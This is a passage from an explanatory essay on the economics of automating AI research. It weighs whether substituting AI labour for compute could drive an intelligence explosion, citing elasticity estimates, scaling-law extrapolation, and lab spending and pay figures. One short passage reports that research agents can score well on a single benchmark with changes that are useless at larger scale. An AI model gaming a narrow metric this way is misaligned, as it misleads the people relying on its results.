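The regressions use 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year, and 11 of them come from DeepMind. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors as large as those they suspected in their data. Allowing for such errors, the first estimate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1.3 and 3.9, and the second between −0.9 and 0.7, a range that includes the old estimate for manufacturing.

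The weakest input is research compute. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to all four laboratories in every year. If the ratio was off by the same factor throughout, the error would not affect the regression, which uses only changes. But if laboratories gradually devoted a larger share of their compute to experiments, compute per researcher grew faster than they estimated.

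This assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The same training figures also appear on both sides of their equation, once as the size of frontier runs and once, divided by three, as research compute. Once these cancel out, the −0.10 means only that, after adjusting for the size of training runs, headcount was very slightly higher when wages were higher relative to the price of compute. This is very weak evidence about whether researchers can do without large experiments.

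The wage figures are partly guesses too. DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs up to 2023, but OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit and had no shares to give its staff. Whitfill and Wu filled most of the gaps with salaries from job advertisements and pay websites, and assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. If the rest, much of it in shares, grew faster than salaries as the companies became more valuable, researchers became more expensive than the data show. In the invented laboratory, suppose that shares had doubled the cost of a researcher and the data had missed it. Compute would then have become four times cheaper relative to staff, not two times, and the first version's elasticity would fall from 3.3 to 1.7. It is also hard to assign the value of shares to a particular year, since neither the company nor the employee knows what they will eventually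 be worth.

The estimates depend just as much on how the price of compute is measured. Whitfill and Wu use the rental price of cloud chips, adjusted for how much calculation each chip does. When they calculated this price differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 makes people and chips mild complements instead of substitutes. The new figure is still too close to 1 to rule out Cobb-Douglas. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, which is uncertain enough that 1 is again possible.

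Another assumption is that laboratories buy the cheapest mix of people and chips. Export controls prevent DeepSeek from doing this. The other laboratories have grown so fast that they may not have been able to hire and train people as quickly as they wanted. If so, their spending reflects how fast they could recruit as much as how useful the recruits were.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed its result, and the result changed completely. That is a good reason to doubt the first estimate, but it does little to support the second, since both versions may leave out something important. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

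The same paper suggests ways to get better evidence. Laboratories could run the kind of randomised experiment that Ho and Whitfill want, but vary labour as well as compute, and save money by using AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

Managers' answers about a hypothetical laboratory would help to establish the weights of compute and researchers and the parallelisation penalty, but would probably reveal little about the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. If the inputs start with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 41 percent at an elasticity of 1, and no manager can judge a hypothetical laboratory that precisely. Questions about ten or a hundred times as much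 labour would distinguish better between elasticities, but managers have no experience of such large changes. An experiment with AI agents could test increases of that size directly.

### What the growth of compute since 2012 implies

Ryan Greenblatt argued against the formula itself in an online discussion of Davidson's essay. Compute for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012. He estimated that research labour has grown only about a hundredfold since then, after allowing for quality and the parallelisation penalty. If the two were strong complements, this uneven growth should have made one of them almost useless by now.

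Suppose both inputs in the formula had a weight of 0.5 in 2012. If r were −0.4, the weight of compute would since have fallen to 0.4 percent, so one percent more chips would now raise the pace of research by only 0.004 percent. Companies would have little reason to buy more chips for research, yet they are buying them as fast as they can. If r were −0.2, the weight would have fallen to about 6 percent, which is still low but less implausible.

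Assuming that the inputs are in balance today and were badly out of balance in 2012 would avoid this result, but it would also give labour a weight of only 0.4 percent in 2012. Hiring better researchers would then have made almost no difference in the years when a few researchers were inventing much of modern AI.

The ceiling also applies to adding compute. A laboratory with today's researchers and only an abacus could use the formula with r at −0.4 to conclude that modern chips would make it no more than six times as fast. Davidson replied that this laboratory would have no reason to give both inputs equal weight, because its researchers would clearly be nearly worthless without something to run experiments on. Today's laboratories pay heavily for both more chips and more good researchers, so he considers equal weights a fair description of the present.

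This answers the abacus example better than it answers the argument from history. Davidson accepted that the argument was compelling against the simple version of the formula and a further reason to expect r to be above −0.2.

Davidson thought the argument was weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments. Laboratories can't run vastly more of these than in 2012, because the experiments have grown along with the models. He guessed that their number had fallen slightly, while effective research labour had risen about tenfold. With r at −0.4, labour's weight would have dropped from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.28. Compute would have become scarcer, but researchers would still be worth hiring, which he considered roughly realistic.

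Greenblatt also assumes that the formula has stayed the same since 2012, although the technology of doing research has changed. With modern software, one engineer can run a job on thousands of chips, which nobody could do at the time of AlexNet. If such tools let each researcher do the work of many, effective labour grew by far more than a hundredfold, and it could have stayed in balance with compute even if the two are complements.

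Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof that the elasticity of substitution can't be determined solely from data on output, inputs and what each input adds, because a change in technology could produce the same data. Estimating it also requires prices that change for a reason unrelated to technology, such as the weather in their study of factories.

The difficulty applies equally to the four laboratories. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid it by using the general level of skilled wages near each laboratory, and got similar results, 2.77 and 0.13. But the laboratories were concentrated in London, San Francisco and Hangzhou, and a decade of skilled-wage trends in three cities is a much poorer substitute for an experiment than wage differences across thousands of American factories.

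Greenblatt also suggested a formula in which more compute always helps, but extra labour can multiply the results of a given amount of compute only up to some limit. This would fit if there were a best possible way to design an experiment. It also implies that a laboratory that expanded compute and labour together would eventually reach a point where more researchers added nothing. Greenblatt found that hard to believe, while Davidson didn't think it so strange. Neither expected the limit to matter before research had become about ten times as fast.

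### When discoveries make the inputs more productive

A different criticism is that the constant-elasticity formula describes a single moment. It gives the pace for a certain amount of labour and compute, but discoveries change how much a laboratory can do with both. Some participants in the debate therefore prefer a model in the style of the economist Charles Jones, who described how the stock of ideas grows over time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as:

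growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. Lambda is the parallelisation exponent from the previous section, and beta measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in step with A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so each improvement helps to produce the next. Progress accelerates if lambda is larger than beta and slows down if lambda is smaller.

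Epoch AI estimated the ratio of lambda to beta from the development of the chess program Stockfish. The estimate was 0.83, just below the threshold of 1, but it was uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1. Epoch measured effort by the number of tests that developers had run on proposed changes, so the estimate can't show whether Stockfish improved because of its programmers' ideas or because of the computers that tested them.

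The basic model leaves out experiments, as Epoch AI warns, and so do some newer models. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, and the equation includes no other compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has an elasticity below 1, but this is between different research tasks, some of which only people can do. Compute in that model runs AI researchers, and the paper leaves its other uses to later work. Neither model can show whether a laboratory with plenty of labour would run short of experiments.

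Whitfill and Wu use the constant-elasticity formula to calculate research effort, E, in an equation like Jones's. In their model, if AI labour and compute are complements and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to cause such acceleration. With Cobb-Douglas, unlimited acceleration requires lambda multiplied by the weight of labour to exceed beta. If the inputs are substitutes, lambda alone has to exceed beta.

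The weight given to labour makes a large difference. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes a weight of about two thirds for compute. With that weight, its figures for the growth of staff, compute and efficiency at OpenAI give a ratio of lambda to beta of about 0.96. AI would multiply only labour, which has the remaining third of the weight, so the effective ratio is about 0.32, far below the threshold. Even if labour had slightly more weight than compute, the effective ratio would be only about 0.57.

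But better software might also let experiments use less compute, by reducing the amount it takes to train a model of a given ability. If the efficiency of experiments improves as fast as the efficiency of AI researchers, both inputs grow together and neither limits the other, so the elasticity no longer decides whether progress accelerates. In an online discussion of their study, Whitfill and Wu accepted this as a good point and noted that it would also make their first estimate wrong, because compute would have become cheaper for research than its rental price suggests.

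Running AI researchers and running experiments may not become more efficient together. An AI researcher mostly uses a finished model, whereas many experiments train new ones, so a discovery that reduces the compute needed for one may do little for the other. If experiments lag behind and the inputs are complements, progress again depends on the slower of the two. The gain also disappears if a laboratory has to use all the compute it saves to test larger models. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and it is unclear whether they do.

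## How large an experiment has to be

Much of the dispute about compute depends on whether researchers can keep testing ideas on small models of a fixed size. If they can, a growing stock of chips lets them run more tests every year. If a test is useful only when its size grows with that of the best model, they may run no more tests than before, however many chips the laboratory buys.

Suppose a laboratory has enough experiment compute this year for ten frontier training runs, and each test of an idea uses 1 percent as much compute as a frontier run. It can run 1,000 tests. If its experiment compute triples every year while the compute for a frontier run grows fivefold, and tests stay at 1 percent of a frontier run, it can run only 600 tests next year. The number of tests will keep falling by 40 percent a year.

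| Year | Experiment compute | Compute for one frontier run | Tests at 1% of frontier size | Tests at the original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 500 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 2,500 | 360 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 12,500 | 216 | 27,000 |

A laboratory that could keep using the original tests might soon have more chips than its researchers could use, while one that needed tests at 1 percent of frontier size would fall further short of chips every year. If the necessary size tripled every year, the number of tests a laboratory could run would stay the same.

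These growth rates resemble the historical ones. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. But data on training runs since 2024 are sparse, and GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. When the largest training run stops growing, the number of tests that can be run at 1 percent of its size grows as fast as experiment compute.

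Denain and Wu's spending figures can be used to estimate roughly how many such tests a laboratory can run. Final training took a tenth to a quarter of research and development compute. If that was a single run, the rest would have been enough for three to nine more runs of that size, or 300 to 900 tests at 1 percent of that size. Some of the rest went to other things, such as synthetic data. A laboratory with a thousand researchers therefore couldn't give each of them even one such test a year.

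### Testing small and extrapolating

Laboratories try many ideas on small models and retest a few on larger ones. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, each with a ten-thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, then retests the best 50 at a hundredth and the best three at a fifth. The three stages use 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 times the compute of a frontier run. Testing twice as many ideas in the first stage would increase total compute by only about 8 percent if the laboratory still retested only 50. Extra researchers could therefore be very useful without extra chips, but only if small tests rank ideas roughly as large ones would.

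To predict how a method will do at full size, researchers use scaling laws, which are formulas they fit to a series of runs of increasing size. The usual formula gives a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

loss = floor + a / parameters^b + c / data^d

A model's loss has a floor, the amount that would remain with unlimited data and unlimited parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). If a laboratory increases data and parameters in the best proportion, each doubling of compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same percentage.

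Fitting a line through results from experiments of several sizes can show more than any single experiment. In an invented example, the loss above the floor is compute^(−0.05) for an old method and 1.05 × compute^(−0.06) for a new one.

| Compute (smallest test = 1) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.458 |

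The new method does worse in all three small tests, but its disadvantage shrinks from 5 percent to 0.3 percent. At a million times the compute it is clearly better, and the old method would need about six times as much compute to match it. A laboratory that looked only at the smallest test would have rejected the new method. But long extrapolations magnify small errors. If the new method's loss in the third test were measured 1 percent too high, extending a line through the first and third tests would give a compute saving of only about threefold instead of sixfold.

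Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, investigated how small such tests can be. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. Other researchers had found laws based on models below 100 million parameters unreliable. Lourie and colleagues think this was mainly because settings were poorly tuned, such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune. About 8 percent of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

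A model with 4 million parameters can be tuned thoroughly with little compute. Training a billion-parameter model once takes as much compute as training the small one 65,536 times, so trying 256 combinations of settings on the small model takes less than half a percent of the compute for one large run.

Lourie and colleagues then tested whether a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range, should go before or after each main processing step. This question had occupied the field for nearly three years. Their small experiments, which used about as much computing power as five runs of a billion-parameter model, suggested that putting the layers before each step works better, as designers do today. But the researchers already knew the accepted answer, so this was an easier test than predicting the outcome of an open question.

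The results also show the limits of extrapolation. The scaling laws worked for models about eight times as large as the largest ones used to fit them. For still larger models, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave widely different estimates of the floor, the lowest loss that scaling could reach. If the two transformer designs could have different floors, the design that otherwise looked worse even appeared to become the better one at large enough scale. The method also doesn't cover research on training data, because models with the same loss have similar abilities only if they learned from the same data.

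Whitfill and Wu include skill at extrapolation in their count of near-frontier experiments:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from a full one, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, but in the example at the start of this section, x would have to grow by two thirds every year to keep the number of useful experiments steady. After ten years, researchers would have to extrapolate about 165 times as far as they do now. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether people or AI could get better at extrapolating that quickly.

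### Where small tests mislead

Even well-known scaling laws have been wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that laboratories with more compute should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training data, and developers trained early language models on too little text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Later work traced much of the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count.

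A design may train smoothly in a small model but become unstable in a large one, for example because errors build up as signals pass through more layers. Putting normalisation first helps most in deep models, which also take more computing power to test. A small test may therefore miss most of the value of a change that prevents such failures.

Small tests may be least useful for reinforcement learning on long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in about 60 percent of attempts, but one that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds in about one attempt in 70,000. A training method that doubled the weaker model's success rate would still look useless in a test of a few thousand attempts. Researchers can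 use shorter tasks or reward partial progress, but then they have to guess whether the result will hold for the long task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning are largely unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how well laboratories have solved this problem.

### How much compute past innovations took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the compute for all the models its researchers had trained.

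The total computation used to develop each innovation varies enormously. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, on a single machine with eight chips. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once, took almost 10,000 times as many in 2024. Nine innovations took hardly any computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips for a short time. Testing one technique for splitting a model across machines took the equivalent of almost 500 H100s.

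Without those nine, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than a fixed test size would imply but slower than the growth of frontier training runs. A laboratory whose experiment compute tripled every year could run about 19 percent more such projects each year. The 2.5-fold figure may overstate how quickly the requirements grew, because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to. But Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and most later checks on larger models, which could have taken far more compute than the published experiments.

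Barnett then asked how many innovations researchers could have developed under a strict compute limit. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The recent innovations in his list give less reason to think that small tests are enough. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than a thousand times as much compute as the transformer. The half of the list that could still have been developed under the limit on total compute consists mostly of older ideas and better ways of using hardware.

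### How much of the gain depends on scale

Counting innovations also treats a minor improvement as equal to the transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much compute each change saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found nothing close to that gain in small models.

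Researchers removed known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from LSTMs, the type of network that preceded transformers, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. The total gain was still less than 100-fold when the researchers included published estimates for improvements they couldn't test.

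Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 models gives an advantage of 352-fold. The switch to Chinchilla scaling adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

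That 88 percent depends on a very long extrapolation from small models, the kind Lourie and colleagues found unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs could alter the result, although the two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found little sign that new methods changed the slopes. But it relied on historical models, whose compute grew as their algorithms improved, so the two effects are hard to separate.

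Barnett expects researchers to keep finding many improvements with little compute even if chips are scarce. Gundlach and colleagues, however, think that limits on compute could slow progress substantially, because laboratories would struggle to recognise the methods that work best at scale and to benefit from them.

The transformer gives each side some support. Its inventors needed few chips, but most of its value appeared in much larger models. In small runs it was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, so a laboratory with few chips could have seen that the idea was good, but not how good it would become. A method that looks worse in small models and better in large ones would be much easier to miss. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example. Laboratories may have discarded such methods after the first test, so lists of successful innovations would tend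 to omit them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found methods that work best at scale because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them. With a fixed supply of chips, they might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as some university researchers do now. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

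### Research agents on small models

AI agents have made it much easier to run many small tests. In a simple system called autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent changes a training script, runs it and keeps the change if the result improves. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that studies of this and similar systems mostly measure progress on a single problem. An agent can score well on such a measure with changes that would be useless in a larger model.

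In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an agent write programs for choosing training documents and test each one on a model with 125 million parameters. Each program got four training runs of about ten minutes on an H100, so a search of 200 programs took roughly 130 chip-hours. They then used the best programs, without further tuning, to train larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

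The results transferred only partly to larger models. At 125 million parameters, the program that the agent had optimised for loss beat a random choice of documents by a small but consistent margin. At 1.3 billion, random choice had a slightly lower loss. A second program, optimised for scores on 22 standard tasks, scored 0.273 at the largest size, compared with 0.261 for random choice. But its three runs varied by about that much, and at 537 million parameters it had scored lower than random choice. Both programs did better than several selection methods designed by people, so the search was worthwhile even if its advantage over random choice is uncertain.

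*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a clearer failure. An agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters and found that mixup, a technique that blends training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. In a classifier with 22 million parameters, mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The agent had reused its old settings for the larger classifier and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The larger classifier also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of 10, which may explain the reversal better than its size does. An agent that doesn't notice when conditions have changed can waste larger, more expensive experiments.

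Other methods found in small experiments have worked well at larger scale. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, came out of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Meng and colleagues report that it now competes with the standard method in large-scale training. Muon was found by people, but it shows that small tests can produce methods that are useful in large-scale training.

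When tests are cheap, good ideas may become the scarcer input. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that carried out post-training, the further training of a model after pretraining, for about $12,000 in chip time and AI use. Once the system had removed most practical obstacles, the clearest remaining limit was the lack of variety in the agents' ideas.

### When the same test gets cheaper

Better algorithms partly make up for a shortage of chips by reducing the compute needed for any fixed test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If experiment compute also triples every year, a laboratory can train seven to eight times as many models of that quality each year as it could the year before.

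Better algorithms may save less computing power in the smallest tests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over a decade for training runs of about 10^16 operations, a smaller gain than the improvement in hardware.

A more basic limit is that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. Whitfill and Wu point out that they raise the effective compute of experiments and of training runs in the same proportion. A laboratory that could run 1,000 tests at 1 percent of frontier size can still run only 1,000 at that percentage after its algorithms become three times as efficient.

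Cheaper tests help most with methods that start to work once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. If reinforcement learning from human feedback works for any model as good as GPT-3, researchers can study it at lower cost every year. Cheaper tests help much less with problems that first appear in the newest models, such as instability in a network deeper than any before it, or learning from tasks that no smaller model can finish.

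## What laboratories pay for chips and for people

Whenever a laboratory sets a budget, it has to choose between buying another thousand chips and hiring another ten researchers. Knowing how much compute an experiment needs isn't enough to make that choice. If laboratories choose well, their spending shows how much they think each input adds.

### When the last dollar adds the same

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, one percent more of an input raises the pace of progress by that input's weight, in percent. The more a laboratory already spends on an input, the more that extra one percent costs. The gain from an extra dollar is therefore:

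gain from a dollar of pay = labour's weight / spending on staff

gain from a dollar of chips = compute's weight / spending on chips

Whitfill and Wu assume that their four laboratories spend well. A laboratory that spends well makes these two gains equal, which under this formula happens when each input's share of the budget equals its weight.

The invented laboratory pays $100 million for research staff and $300 million for chips, with a weight of 0.55 for labour. It should move $120 million from chips to staff. At unchanged prices, it would then have 2.2 times the labour and 0.6 times the chips, and would progress 23 percent faster on the same budget. After the move, another $1 million would raise the pace by 0.25 percent whether spent on staff or chips.

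When a laboratory divides its budget well, an extra dollar adds as much to research whether it goes to chips or staff, even if chips take most of the money. Suppose compute had a weight of 0.75, so that a well-run laboratory spent three quarters of its budget on chips. One percent more compute would add three times as much as one percent more labour, but would also cost three times as much. A manager with a spare dollar would have no reason to prefer chips. A huge chip bill therefore doesn't show that a laboratory needs chips more than people.

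Conversely, if a laboratory spends well, its budget shares show the weights. For small changes, this holds even if the true formula isn't Cobb-Douglas. But the shares can't show whether there is a limit to what one input can achieve without more of the other. Someone who needs matching left and right shoes pays for both, although a second left shoe alone would be useless. The shares also can't show whether a laboratory is spending well, because the inference assumes that it is.

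### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. The estimate relies on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the end of the year. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research compute. Epoch AI doubled the research compute figure because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two.

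Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models, leaving roughly $4.5 billion for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Whitfill and Wu based their estimate of staff costs on a report in The Information that OpenAI paid $700 million in salaries that year. They assume salaries were 40 percent of total pay, which puts staff costs, including shares, at $1.75 billion. Labour's share of the research budget depends on which costs are counted.

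| Compute counted | Salaries only ($0.7 billion) | Salaries and shares ($1.75 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported ($1 billion) | 41% | 64% |
| All research compute except final runs ($4.5 billion) | 13% | 28% |

Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour and the Gemini researcher's 0.3 both fall within the table's range. The bottom row is closer to the right measure for the formula, because OpenAI probably counted many experiments as training. But the pay figures include people who do no research, which overstates labour's share.

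### Three companies in 2025

Epoch AI made a similar comparison for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
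|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | included above | 86 | 48 |
| Staff as a share of staff plus research compute | at most 41% | 25% | 28% |

MiniMax and Z.ai spent similar shares of their money on staff, but companies in the same country face similar prices, so comparing them reveals little about how easily laboratories can substitute staff for chips. A better test would compare laboratories that face very different wages, as Oberfield and Raval did with factories.

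OpenAI has no comparable public breakdown for these years. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 put total costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. That is consistent with the $17 billion estimate. Neither total separates research from serving customers.

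### Anthropic's 2026 filing

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives better figures, though it doesn't state research compute directly. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about five times as much as a year earlier, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

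Anthropic's personnel costs were $4.863 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*. The third quarter accounted for $1.711 billion, which leaves about $3.15 billion for the first half. These costs cover all staff, from researchers to salespeople, and most of the total was pay in shares.

Anthropic had not yet recorded all of that pay as an expense, because some share awards depended on the company going public. If it had listed on June 30, it would have immediately recorded another $2.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Part of that sum was for work done before 2026.

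The next table shows how much these choices matter for the first half of 2026. The row on AI agents uses an invented figure, because Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its own agents use.

| What counts | Labour's share of research spending |
|---|---|
| Technical staff only, at the average cost per employee | 23% |
| All staff | 35% |
| All staff, leaving out a tenth to a quarter of the compute as final training runs | 37 to 41% |
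| All staff, if a fifth of the compute ran AI agents and counts as labour | 48% |
| All staff, with the $2.9 billion of unbooked share awards | 51% |

The parallelisation penalty lowers the share that a well-run laboratory should spend on staff, so shares below Greenblatt's 0.55, as most of these are, can still fit his weights. With those weights, the share would be 46 percent if lambda is 0.7 and 27 percent if lambda is 0.3. Anthropic's accounts therefore fit Greenblatt's weights if large teams waste much of their effort, and the Gemini researcher's weights if they waste little.

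### Offers to star researchers

The industry's most famous pay figures are for individuals. In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his best staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026). OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to persuade its staff to stay. Altman was describing a competitor's offers and had an interest in making his staff look valuable and loyal.

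At $2 an hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 H100 chips for a year. A company that offers one researcher that much presumably expects them to add more than those chips would, which suggests that exceptional researchers are very scarce. The offer is much weaker evidence about ordinary researchers, who might add little at any salary if they are waiting for chips.

High pay can result from having a lot of compute. Someone whose judgement makes $5 billion a year of experiments 2 percent more productive is worth $100 million a year to the laboratory. At a laboratory that runs $50 million a year of experiments, the same person would be worth $1 million a year. If people and chips are complements, pay offers should rise with chip budgets, so such a rise doesn't show that chips have become plentiful.

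Offers like these also make hiring more expensive than the average salary suggests. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year might have to offer $1.05 million to attract ten more. If the existing staff then demand the same, the ten recruits add $60.5 million to the annual payroll, or about $6 million each. OpenAI's retention bonus shows that this can happen. A laboratory in this position may stop hiring even though another researcher would be worth well over $1 million a year to it.

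### The queue for chips at Google

Google researchers have had to compete for chips that the company designs. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found Elorian. His account appears in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times.

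Ioannis Antonoglou thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training and left in 2024 to co-found ReflectionAI. Dai said that Google paused some research projects for about three months that year because of a large training run, and that some people abandoned their work. Dai also said that researchers who want more chips now often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini.

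These accounts show that Google's researchers had more ideas than they could test, but not that chips were worth more to Google than people at the prices it pays for each. Researchers who don't pay for chips will ask for them even for an experiment worth 50 cents per chip-hour, when the chip could earn $2 an hour elsewhere, so unmet demand doesn't prove that the company needed more chips.

Before its merger with DeepMind, Google Brain gave researchers credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price rose and fell with demand. Some pooled their credits or used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Such a market can shorten the queue for chips without adding any, because people with less valuable experiments wait for a lower price. It would have been far more informative if teams could also have exchanged credits for money to hire people, because the exchange rate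 would have shown whether they needed chips or staff more.

Paying customers also want the chips. Speaking about Google's own AI chips, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors". Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was short of compute in the near term. Much of the researchers' wait for chips may therefore be due to demand for finished AI products.

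This demand makes research compute more expensive than the accounts show, because a laboratory that uses a chip for research gives up what a customer would have paid for it. Anthropic earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and said that demand exceeded its supply of compute. Extra capacity might have earned less than this average. But even if the lost profit only doubled the cost of research chips, labour's share of Anthropic's research spending would fall from 35 to 21 percent. If Anthropic still judged the research worth that cost, it must value experiments more than it appears to from its spending on them.

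Former employees' complaints aren't a fair sample of what Google's researchers think, and several of these people now run companies that compete for the same talent. Their actions are stronger evidence than their complaints. Anna Goldie, another former DeepMind researcher, left although Google offered her more compute to stay. Her new company, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered. Investors were evidently willing to pay market prices for chips to test ideas like hers. But her success also means that the chips were for sale, so at Google she had lacked priority in getting them.

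Google's offer to Goldie also makes it harder to separate the budget for chips from the budget for people. Chips that a company gives a researcher to keep her are partly pay, though they appear in the accounts as compute.

### Meta's job cuts

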